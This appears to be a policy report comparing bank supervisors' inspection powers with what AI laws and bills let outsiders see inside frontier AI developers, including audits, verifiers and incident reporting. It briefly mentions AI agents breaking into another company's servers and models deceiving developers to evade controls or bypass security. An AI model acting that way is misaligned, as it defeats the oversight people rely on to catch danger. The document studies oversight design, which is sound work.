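British regulators can make a bank pay for an outside investigation. Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority or the Prudential Regulation Authority require a report from a "skilled person," typically an accounting, law or consulting firm. The regulator sets the subject and either approves the bank's choice of firm or appoints one itself. Anyone who provides services to the bank on that subject must give the skilled person reasonable help.

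Outside reviews suit a regulator that lacks its own specialists, as an AI regulator probably would. It matters that the regulator can appoint the reviewer, because a reviewer whom the company selects and pays may want more work from it later. The regulator must also know enough to ask for a review of the right subject.

A second British rule requires firms to be open and cooperative with both authorities and to disclose, even if not asked, anything of which the regulator "would reasonably expect notice." In 2013 the Financial Services Authority, their predecessor, fined the insurer Prudential £30 million for failing to disclose its plan to buy the Asian insurer AIA for $35.5 billion before the regulator learned of it from press reports.

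A similar duty would be useful at an AI developer, where an outsider may not know that a model exists. But the duty covers only what the firm knows. OpenAI could have disclosed the June 27 alert before the Hugging Face break-in if someone had recognized that a regulator would want to hear about it.

The European Central Bank (ECB), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, assigns each of them a standing team that follows it throughout the year. For an on-site inspection, the ECB appoints a different group, whose head cannot come from the standing team. The inspectors interview staff, trace individual transactions through the bank's systems, draw samples and test the models the bank uses to calculate risk. They then write a report, on which the bank can comment, and the standing team follows up. The ECB can arrive without notice when a warning would spoil the inspection.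 The inspectors need time to learn about the bank afresh, but they are also less likely than the standing team to have grown used to its explanations.

### Secrecy, privilege and penalties

Banks give supervisors information that they would resist giving anyone else, partly because the law limits who can see it. Examination reports, ratings and related correspondence are confidential supervisory information, which neither the agency nor the bank may freely disclose. A bank may show the report to its directors and staff and, under conditions, to its outside lawyers and auditors, but it may not tell investors its rating. The Freedom of Information Act exempts examination reports from public requests. In Britain, section 348 of the 2000 Act restricts what regulators may pass on.

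A company that shows its lawyers' advice to an outsider normally loses the privilege that keeps the advice out of court, so a bank that answered an examiner candidly could be giving evidence to anyone who later sued it. Since 2006, section 1828(x) of the US banking code has let a bank give privileged material to a supervisor and keep the privilege against everyone else. It is still disputed whether US examiners can compel a bank to hand over such material, but British regulators cannot use their powers under the 2000 Act to demand privileged communications.

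An AI developer in the United States has no general protection of this kind. If its lawyers reviewed a safety incident and the developer voluntarily gave their review to an outside evaluator, a court might well let a plaintiff obtain the review. The developer therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse to share it, even with nothing to hide from the evaluator.

Under federal criminal law, a person who makes a false entry in a bank's books with intent to deceive an examiner faces up to 30 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Corruptly obstructing an examination carries up to five years in prison. Examiners' sampling of loan files makes these penalties a stronger deterrent, because someone who falsifies a loan's grade can't know whether an examiner will open that file.

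Secrecy also protects supervisors from criticism. Tarullo argues that the opacity that makes supervision necessary also makes it hard for agency leaders to monitor their examiners, and for Congress and the public to monitor the agencies. A lenient examiner can look like a skillful one for years, until a bank fails. *Regulatory Monitors* (Van Loo 2019) compares front-line inspectors across government to police officers, because both decide when and how to enforce the law, and notes that scholars have studied inspectors far less. According to a review of the article in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, these officials largely escape the procedural checks that administrative law places on agencies.

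The usual argument for keeping bank examinations confidential is that candor depends on it. Supervisors can compel a bank to produce documents, but it is much harder to make a risk manager share unrecorded doubts, which may be the most useful thing an examiner hears. The argument is plausible, but it supports temporary secrecy better than permanent secrecy. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve published its confidential letters to the bank. Section 481 has also long allowed the Comptroller to publish its report on a national bank that has not complied with its recommendations within 120 days, after giving 90 days' notice.

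Part of the case for keeping bank ratings secret is that news of a poor rating could start a run and destroy a bank that might have recovered. This does not apply to AI developers, which have no depositors. Their own reasons for secrecy justify withholding particular details more than withholding the overseer's conclusion.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The Federal Reserve has kept its legal powers but now tells its staff to use them more sparingly. *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Guynn and Williams, 2026), an April memo from the heads of its supervision division, extends a first version from October 2025. Examiners may now issue a finding on safety grounds only if a deficiency has caused significant harm to a bank's finances or creates a significant probability of it. An enforcement action on those grounds requires "abnormal" harm or an abnormal probability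 of it, where "abnormal" means substantially higher than significant. Senior officials can grant exceptions.

The memo also changes who confirms that a bank has fixed a problem. If the bank's internal audit department has tested the fix, examiners should generally review the auditors' work and, if it is satisfactory, rely on it instead of doing their own testing. Examiners test the fix themselves if the bank has no internal audit department, if they consider the department ineffective, or if it has not tested the fix. They also should not wait to see whether a fix lasts. If it fails later, they can issue a new finding.

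Supervisors already relied on internal audit to some extent before the change, and the Federal Reserve's *Internal audit function and its outsourcing supplemental policy statement* linked that reliance to how effective the auditors were. The change makes this reliance the normal practice and responds to a real complaint about delays in closing findings. The inspector general examined six findings from reviews that compared several banks, and supervisors had taken several months to close five of them after receiving the banks' evidence. The sample was small and selected by judgment, but staff described the same delays in interviews.

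Supervisors assess a bank's internal auditors roughly once every three years. The inspector general's report also urges the Federal Reserve to consider doing so more often, now that it relies on them more. An audit department could deteriorate soon after a good assessment and keep vouching for the bank's repairs until the next one. Supervisors also depend more than before on information from inside the bank.

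Other changes affect what supervisors learn. Reviews of the same subject across several of the largest banks now need a senior official's approval, although they can reveal that a practice every bank calls normal is dangerous. Tarullo cites a report that the Federal Reserve planned to cut its supervision staff by 30%. But a bank that finds its own deficiency and promptly starts to fix it will usually receive only a nonbinding observation, which gives banks more reason to look for problems and report them.

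When the Federal Reserve (2025) announced the first version, Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, said the aim was to sharpen supervision by concentrating on material financial risks. Tarullo criticizes light-touch supervision but shares part of the complaint. He says efforts to standardize examiners' work can burden banks with pointless demands and discourage the independent judgment that supervision exists to supply. Waiting for material financial risk is a problem because the early evidence is often poor procedures and missing documents. At an AI developer, the equivalent might be an alert that nobody escalated.

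### Whether the model suits AI developers

Wills proposes applying this approach to AI in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*. Wills defines supervision as broad powers to gather information combined with discretion to act on it. The law would prohibit activities such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power unless the developer accepted supervision. Supervisors could learn about unreleased models by reading internal documents, attending meetings and interviewing employees at any level. At first they might mostly spread good practice among developers. If they found serious risks, they could delay a release, require changes or revoke a license.

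*Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (Wills, 2025) recommends supervision only for industries that meet three conditions: no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters enough to justify giving officials so much discretion, and supervision could achieve it. AI plausibly meets the first, because fixed rules go out of date quickly and rules on products don't cover AI that developers use internally. Whether it meets the second depends on how likely one thinks the severe harms are, and Wills acknowledges that these are still speculative. The third is the most doubtful, because supervision in banking has several supports that AI lacks.

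Bank examiners can compare two banks' loans because both record balances, payments and losses in similar terms, and in time each loan is repaid or isn't. AI developers have no agreed measure of how dangerous a model is. The LessWrong essay concedes this and argues that it favors flexible supervisors over fixed rules. It does, but it will also make a supervisor's orders harder to justify and easier for a company to contest. Access would still be useful for simpler questions that don't depend on such a measure, such as whether staff read the monitoring alerts or whether the published test results include the bad ones.

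Banks also receive public support. Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision* describes supervisors as representing a government that has in effect guaranteed the financial system. An American Affairs review of their work connects this to deposit insurance. The government pays when an insured bank fails, so it has a claim to limit the bank's risks. It can also threaten to withdraw the insurance. AI developers have no equivalent guarantee, which is why Wills's scheme needs a license that the government can revoke. But the other half of the standard case for regulating banks, in Tarullo's summary, is the harm that a failure does to people outside the bank. That reasoning extends to AI if its accidents could be large.

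The shortage of examiners may be the most immediate obstacle. US agencies have trained bank examiners for more than 150 years, but AI companies can outbid any government for the few people who understand frontier training. Even an experienced regulator like the Securities and Exchange Commission lacks the technical expertise to evaluate models for cyber or biological threats, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Banking law offers a partial remedy, since fees from banks fund the OCC and the Comptroller can set salaries outside the ordinary civil service scale. An AI supervisor could manage with a small staff, if it could recruit one, because only three to six American companies are at the frontier by the LessWrong essay's count.

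Supervisors in close contact with a company may come to see its interests as their own or hope to work there. Wills's remedies include moving supervisors to a different company at least every five years, making them wait before they can take a job in the industry, and doing more reviews that compare companies. The Federal Reserve has just restricted these comparative reviews.

Supervisors would also be a target for spies. *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a blog post hostile to bank-style oversight of AI, objects that the US government cannot keep such secrets safe. The post offers little evidence, but in April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had read emails of its executives and employees containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. The LessWrong essay suggests that supervisors examine model weights only at the company's offices and never take a copy. That would protect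 the weights, but not the supervisors' notes about weaknesses in the company's security.

The banking comparison can also make arrangements that lack a supervisor's powers seem stronger than they are. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, cited embedded bank supervisors as a precedent for placing outside evaluators in AI companies. The banking scholar Julie Andersen Hill replied that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop an activity or change its management, and in extreme cases can close it, while these evaluators could only investigate and report. CNBC reported the exchange, and the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered CNBC's story in *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026). Hill is right about the difference in power, but evaluators who can publish may still change what boards, regulators and customers know, which bank examiners usually cannot do because they are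 bound by secrecy. Hill also accepts that bank supervisors have missed major failures and that constant supervision favors large companies, which can more easily afford it.

### The six questions for bank supervisors

American and European bank supervisors can get access to records and staff without evidence of wrongdoing. They differ mainly in what starts an inspection and who carries it out.

| Question | US federal examiners | UK regulators | European Central Bank |
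|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right? | The calendar, usually every 12 months; continuous teams at the largest banks | The regulator's decision; firms must also volunteer important matters | A yearly plan or a particular concern, with or without notice |
| What does it cover? | All the bank's affairs, relevant dealings with affiliates, and contracted services | Information the regulator reasonably needs for its work | Information the ECB needs to supervise, including from outsourcing providers |
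| Which sources does it reach? | Summaries, records, staff under oath, and the supervisor's own stress tests | Summaries, records, staff and a skilled person's investigation | Summaries, records, staff and tests of the bank's risk models |
| Who chooses what to examine? | The examiners | The regulator, which also sets the skilled person's subject | The inspection team, within the scope the ECB sets |
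| Who may learn the result? | The bank's board and management, and other supervisors; rarely the public | The regulator and the firm, with legal limits on further disclosure | The bank and its supervisors, under professional secrecy |
| What happens if the company refuses or misleads? | Orders, fines, prison for deceiving or obstructing examiners, and possible loss of the charter | Fines, search warrants and criminal penalties for misleading the regulator | Fines of up to 10% of yearly turnover, and help from national authorities to gain entry |

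## What AI laws and proposed audit regimes let outsiders inspect

No AI law in Europe or the American states gives officials the right to inspect developers on a schedule, as bank examiners can inspect banks. The European Union's AI Act comes closest, because it lets the European Commission demand a developer's documents and test its models for certain purposes. American state laws mostly require developers to report on themselves. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would open far more of a developer's records, but mainly to outside firms that the developer hires.

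### The European Commission's powers

According to Kodama and Chen (2026), the AI Act's safety duties cover any company that has used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the Commission's AI Office grants a waiver. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, published their guide, *Frontier AI safety regulations*, for AI company staff.

Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission demand the technical documents that the Act already requires a developer to keep, plus any further information it needs to assess compliance, even if it doesn't suspect a violation. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer first. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also prompt a request.

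Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Office must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. It can evaluate a model only to check compliance when the documents obtained under Article 91 have proved insufficient, or to investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. It can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The article does not name weights or activations, so a company could dispute how far beyond black-box access the power extends.

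Under the first ground, the Commission has to show that the paperwork is insufficient before it can test, so a developer with complete, reassuring paperwork is the hardest to challenge. The second ground doesn't require this, but it does require a suspected risk, and the Commission may need inside information to suspect one.

A developer that intentionally or negligently refuses a request, or answers it misleadingly, faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require the developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. These powers date only from August 2026, so there is little practice to judge them by.

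Neither article mentions interviews with staff. Models that stay inside the company are also a problem, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Once the company releases a model, the Commission could ask for the training records and might learn about the halfway checkpoint in the earlier example, but by then the company might have been using the model for months.

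A voluntary code of practice fills in some of the detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed its safety chapter. Meta declined. According to the Commission's guidelines, companies that don't sign may receive more requests for information and model access. Signatories agree to bring in independent evaluators for each new frontier model, unless it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. As far as security allows, the evaluators' access may include activations, the model's written reasoning and a version with few safeguards. The code recommends giving them at least twenty business days. The developer chooses the evaluators, and because the code specifies only what access "may include", the developer has considerable room to decide what access is "adequate".

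The code also requires signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Their reports must analyze the root cause, which officials can use as a starting point for questions.

### California's SB 53

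California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies to developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold. Stricter duties apply to "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, works with third parties and protects its model weights. The developer writes its own framework but must then follow it, and the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The developer also sends summaries of the risks from internal use of its models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every quarter.

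Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Kodama and Chen list four kinds of incident: death or injury after loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, unauthorized access to model weights that leads to death or injury, and a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls. If agents broke into another company's servers without injuring anyone, the break-in would probably count only if they had deceived their developer in the process. OpenAI has since called for a law requiring companies to notify an organization promptly when their models bypass its security and access or damage its protected systems.

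*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, describes California's SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while empowering government to verify what they claim. The part about trusting companies fits the statute better than the part about verification. Officials can check that a framework exists and covers the required topics, and they can compare an incident report with the company's public statements or one quarter's summary with the next. But SB 53 gives them no right to sample the logs or test a model. The attorney general can subpoena records in an investigation, but someone has to know enough to open one. The paper itself concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

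The law could still give the state better information. A company that must describe its internal risks every quarter has to assess them, and it takes a risk if it makes false statements that an employee or a rival can contradict. How much the state learns depends on how much detail it requires in the frameworks and summaries.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53, but Kodama and Chen find the two laws otherwise quite similar. Neither law requires an outside audit. A developer must describe how it uses third parties, and an honest description of a very limited review could satisfy that requirement.

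Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent third-party audits from January 1, 2028, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the bill passed with nearly unanimous support despite President Trump's opposition to state AI laws. OpenAI says it supported SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, compares state AI bills up to June 2026 and finds that the strictest ones failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Companies were already publishing safety frameworks, so requiring them to do so changed little. An annual audit is a bigger change, but its value will depend on what auditors may demand to see.

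### The FRONTIER Act's audits and licensed verifiers

Of American laws and bills, H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, specifies in the most detail what outsiders could inspect. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other members. It went to two House committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) recorded no further action as of September.

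The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) places heavier duties on bigger developers. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, both measured over the preceding three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

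Each large developer would have to choose and pay an outside auditor every year to check whether it follows its own published framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor may access all materials, records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the work. The developer may require inspections to take place on its premises and may forbid the auditor to take notes or copies.

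The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses its internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The bill is unclear about which version officials would get. Its audit provisions entitle them only to a redacted copy, but a general rule elsewhere requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. Together, these provisions would probably give the department the full report and the attorney general the redacted one, which looks like a drafting mistake.

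A company can pass this kind of audit by faithfully following a weak framework. The bill would therefore also require very large developers to retain an "independent verification organization" to review whether their safeguards are adequate. A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license these organizations. The developer would choose one and presumably pay it, although the bill leaves detailed rules on funding and conflicts of interest to the Under Secretary.

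The verifier's access is somewhat stronger than the auditor's. It may request access to unredacted materials, records, staff and systems, and the developer may impose only security measures that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The verifier must report any material limits on its access. It also examines risks from internal use, so a developer could not avoid review of a model by not releasing it. In the earlier example, the verifier could ask for the scores from the halfway checkpoint and interview the researcher who found the problem.

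At least every six months, the verifier would also send its findings directly to the Under Secretary, at the same time as it sends them to the developer. The developer would then have 14 days to tell the verifier what it will fix, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that is enough. If the verifier learned that an earlier reassuring conclusion no longer held, it would have to report this within seven days. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Violating such an order would carry fines of up to $10 million a day and, if willful, up to ten years in prison.

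Under the bill, verifiers must treat safeguards as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of both. There is no agreed way to make that calculation, and a sufficiently useful model could pass while remaining quite dangerous. A firm can lose its license if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the firm had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a reason to be careful, but the bill also protects licensed firms from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct.

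Government officials would still depend on these private firms, because the bill gives officials no right to enter a company and examine its systems themselves. They could order an extra assessment at any time and read the unredacted report with its supporting material. But if the Under Secretary distrusted a firm's work, he or she would have to send the same firm back or send another licensed one, whereas a bank supervisor that distrusts an auditor's work can send in its own staff.

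The bill would also stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" might leave room to argue that existing laws would survive, but the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets. Federal law would replace three similar sets of reports with much deeper access. Whether that would be a good trade depends mainly on the verifiers, because states could no longer try something stricter if the verifiers proved timid.

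CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, endorsed the bill's requirement for outside review, the first time the company had backed such a federal mandate. Six days earlier, Lehane (2026) had argued in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that technical assessments belong at the federal level, where one set of standards could govern assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. The argument is reasonable, and a single national regime would also suit a company that now faces several state ones. OpenAI's support makes the requirement more likely to pass, but how much an auditor would see still depends on phrases like "reasonably necessary."

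### What employees may tell regulators

Because SB 53 provides no inspection power, California depends heavily on employees to reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. The law protects California-based staff who assess or manage risks when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety through a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Large developers must also accept anonymous reports through an internal whistleblower process and give the person who made a report monthly updates.

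An older California law protects other employees who report legal violations. An engineer outside the risk team who reports something dangerous but lawful may therefore have no protection. The researcher who found the halfway checkpoint might not be protected even on the risk team. The team had fixed the problem, its significance was uncertain, and a doubt about what the fix had concealed might not count as a "specific and substantial danger."

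Europe offers similar protection to employees whose contracts fall under EU law. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered their reports of AI Act violations, and the AI Office runs an online reporting tool. Most staff of American developers work under American contracts, so the directive does not cover them. Companies that signed the code of practice have separately promised not to retaliate against anyone who reports serious risks to the authorities.

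The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department in confidence, but it does not prohibit retaliation against employees who do so. A broader draft bill that four of the Act's sponsors supported in June did prohibit it, according to a summary by DLA Piper (2026). The omission matters more because the Act would displace state reporting duties. California's whistleblower rules might survive, since they are not on the Act's list of subjects closed to the states. Their protection for reports about violations of SB 53 would cover much less, though, if most of SB 53's obligations no longer applied.

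### California's voluntary audit system

California's governor signed two more AI laws on September 9, 2026, both concerning auditors. SB 813 directs the state's Government Operations Agency to develop a process by 2028 for designating expert firms as independent verification organizations. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the enacted text, which lets a verifier take payment from the company it assesses, at market rates and regardless of the result. The verifier must file a yearly report on its own methods and funding, but the law creates no right to see anything inside a developer. It also states that no company has to hire a verifier.

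AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 2029. After that, unregistered auditors may not sell audits that the law covers. Auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and anyone can report auditors' misconduct to the agency. The auditor gives its report to the company that ordered it, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

These laws may improve the quality of audits without causing any to happen. SB 813 does create one modest incentive, because an audit done to a recognized standard is relevant, though not conclusive, evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system. A company worried about lawsuits might therefore buy an audit. It would choose the auditor, negotiate what the auditor could inspect and receive the result, so regulators would learn from the audit only what the company decided to share.

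The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature," arguing that no objective standards exist for judging auditors and that a registry without them would create distrust, Citizen Portal reported from a committee hearing. The objection has some force, since a place on a state registry can look like an endorsement. But the lack of standards is also a reason to start developing them before a law makes audits mandatory. OpenAI backed both bills in September, acknowledging that it had not previously endorsed some of the California bills it was now supporting and had reconsidered because of recent jumps in model capabilities.

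### What an auditor could conclude at each assurance level

An "audit" can mean anything from a few weeks of questions to permanent surveillance. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, each linking an auditor's access to the conclusion it can support.

At the first level, "limited assurance," an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system. It has black-box access to several versions of the model, can see the model's written reasoning and can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. It also gets an organization chart, some interviews and written assurances from the company. The auditor could properly conclude, for example, that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. It could miss a capability that takes skill to bring out, and would not find a model that the company hadn't mentioned.

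A "moderate assurance" audit takes months and relies mainly on evidence that the auditor gathers directly. The auditor sees some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, records of the company's computing use, and incident reports. It interviews staff from several departments and reads the company's safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also repeats some of the company's tests to check whether the company published only favorable results. The auditor could conclude that the company's tests were sound and that staff followed the release procedure for a particular model. It still has to assume that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it.

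Whether an auditor sees the halfway checkpoint can depend on the sample. A first-level auditor would see it only if the company included it among the versions provided. A second-level auditor might find it in the training logs, but could miss it by drawing logs from a different week.

At the third level, "high assurance," the company no longer controls the sample. The engagement lasts years. The auditor has white-box access to every model and can examine any system or decision, interview anyone relevant and read internal safety communications in real time. The auditor can also use records of computing power to check for undisclosed training runs, and could then state that none had exceeded an agreed size. Someone other than the company must pay for the audit. The auditor could still miss conspirators who had tampered with the monitoring itself.

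The fourth level, "very high assurance," is for cases where even that possibility is unacceptable, such as checking that two rival countries are keeping an agreement on AI. Several independently chosen teams would inspect facilities at short notice, use tamper-evident records and test samples of the computer hardware for signs of interference. They could tell whether a company had obeyed a restriction, even if it was trying hard to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought the third level might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, but only with significant investment soon, and they called both dates uncertain.

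By this measure, SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not reach even the first level, because they do not guarantee any outsider access to a model. The Commission's powers could support work at the first or second level, but only during an evaluation. The FRONTIER Act's verifier might reach the second level and, in theory, some of the third, because it monitors the company continuously and can request any record it reasonably needs. But the developer still hires the verifier, and the bill does not guarantee white-box access to every model or require the records of computing power that would reveal a hidden model.

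### Capacity, security and trade secrets

A law can create a right of access before enough people are trained to use it. A Fortune article (2026) supporting the FRONTIER Act concedes that most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies. The article expects the bill to create a profession of outside verifiers, much as financial audits became an expected sign of a company's credibility, and to give insurers an assessment they could trust. But the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects in its review of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules that third-party audits and risk evaluations depend on methods that do not yet exist.

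The sponsors seem to have expected a shortage of verifiers. Verifiers may subcontract specialized work but remain responsible for it, and a congressional watchdog would report every year on whether there are enough of them. The requirement to retain a verifier starts only a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one that has room for a client. This protects companies from being punished for not hiring a verifier when none is available, but if no qualified firm applied, the requirement would never take effect. The yearly compliance audit requirement does not depend on a verifier being licensed.

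Money is unlikely to be the main constraint on audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second and several million a year above that. A million dollars is 0.01% of the $10 billion in spending that defines a very large developer. Skilled people and the time of the company's own engineers are much scarcer. Audit methods can also develop through use. An auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether a company reported all its test results, but may need one to judge whether the safeguards are adequate.

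Conflicts of interest could undermine even skilled auditors. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) identifies them as one of the main problems with California's reliance on evaluators, along with the difficulty of auditing a general-purpose technology. In a small market, an audit firm that displeases one developer may lose a large part of its income. Brundage and colleagues suggest waiting periods like those proposed for supervisors, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and ways of paying auditors that don't depend on the company.

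Security is a more serious objection to deep access than cost. Spies would target auditors, as they would supervisors, and an auditor who works for several developers might carry ideas from one to another. Export controls may also bar foreign nationals from seeing some material. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers. A developer can keep the material on its premises, lend auditors monitored computers, divide sensitive subjects among different people and hold them liable for leaks.

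These precautions protect the company's secrets, but some also weaken the audit. An auditor who is not allowed to take notes will find it hard to compare a manager's explanation in March with a log from January, or to prove later what the log contained. Secure computing environments might allow testing without exposing the model or the auditor's questions. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried one, but only on small systems outside commercial use. Until the technology improves, letting auditors keep notes in a secure room at the company would be a sensible compromise.

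A company can also cite trade secrets to withhold something embarrassing. Brundage and colleagues would send such disputes to an independent mediator and let auditors draw a negative conclusion from an unjustified refusal, as financial auditors already do. The FRONTIER Act similarly requires its licensed verifiers to report material limits on their access. Such reports discourage refusal, provided that the Under Secretary acts on them.

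### The six questions for AI laws and bills

The RAISE Act would give outsiders much the same access as SB 53, and Illinois adds a yearly audit from 2028. SB 813 and AB 1405 create no right of access.

| Question | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | FRONTIER Act: yearly audit | FRONTIER Act: licensed verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the right? | A Commission request; testing requires insufficient documents or a suspected EU-wide risk | Incidents and a quarterly schedule for summaries | The calendar, once a year | Continuous, with reports at least every six months and extra ones on order |
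| What does it cover? | General-purpose models placed on the EU market | Catastrophic risks, including those from internal use | Compliance with the developer's own framework | Whether safeguards are adequate, including for internal use |
| Which sources does it reach? | Summaries, records and the Commission's own tests | The company's summaries and reports, and what protected employees disclose | Records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary | Unredacted records, staff and systems, as reasonably necessary |
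| Who chooses what to examine? | The Commission | The company | The auditor, whom the developer selects | The verifier, whom the developer selects from licensed firms |
| Who may learn the result? | The Commission and its experts, under confidentiality rules | State officials; the public sees the framework | The developer; officials and the public see redacted versions, though the Under Secretary may get the full text | The Under Secretary and developer at once; the public sees a redacted version |
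| What happens if the company refuses or misleads? | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines of up to $1 million per violation | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day | The same fines, and the verifier must report limits on its access |

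## Economic theory of relying on an informed party's reports

Most of the overseers described so far depend at least partly on reports that the company writes or records that it selects. Since the 1970s, economists have modeled when a decision-maker can rely on information from someone with a stake in the decision. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most of this work into two groups. In one, the informed party can withhold facts but cannot lie, because others can verify whatever it discloses. In the other, it can say anything. A developer that hands over raw test scores roughly fits the first case, and one that assures its board that a model is safe is closer to the second.

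### Why silence can count as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller may label the box vaguely or leave it blank but may not lie, and buyers can count the apples afterward at no cost. Buyers know that the seller has counted them. If the label reads "at least six," buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written seven and charged more. If there is no label, they should conclude that the box is empty. A seller with any apples therefore does best to state the exact number.

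Sellers with the fullest boxes disclose how full they are to stand out, which lowers what buyers expect of unlabeled boxes. Sellers with the next-fullest boxes then have a reason to disclose too, and so on down to the empty box. Economists call this unraveling. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for a salesman with many pieces of data about a product, and noted that a regulated firm trying to persuade a regulator is in the same position.

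If AI developers were like Grossman's seller, overseers would need few information rights. It would be enough to ban false statements and assume that a developer that kept quiet about a test had failed it. But Milgrom's proof requires that the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know," which is much harder than verifying a test score. The buyer can also respond to silence by buying less, while an overseer with no power to delay a model or penalize the company cannot act on its suspicion.

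The result also depends on how much information the listener can absorb. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data, and finds an equilibrium in which the salesman always shows the most favorable pieces. A director who gets a few pages before a quarterly meeting is in a similar position. Letting the director choose which results to see would help more than doubling the number of pages.

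### When nobody can tell whether the company knows

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price but not harm the business. Dye's explanation drops the assumption that outsiders know what information the manager has. As Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026) put it in *Random Disclosure Costs*, an uninformed manager cannot prove it, so an informed one can pretend to be uninformed.

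Suppose that every number of apples from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that there is a 30% chance that the seller never counted. An unlabeled box might now come from an ignorant seller, whose box holds 50 apples on average, or from an informed seller hiding a poor one. Buyers will pay for the average of the two, and an informed seller discloses only a count that beats this average. If q is the chance that the seller is uninformed and τ is the lowest count that an informed seller discloses, the balance is:

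q × (50 − τ) = (1 − q) × τ² / 200

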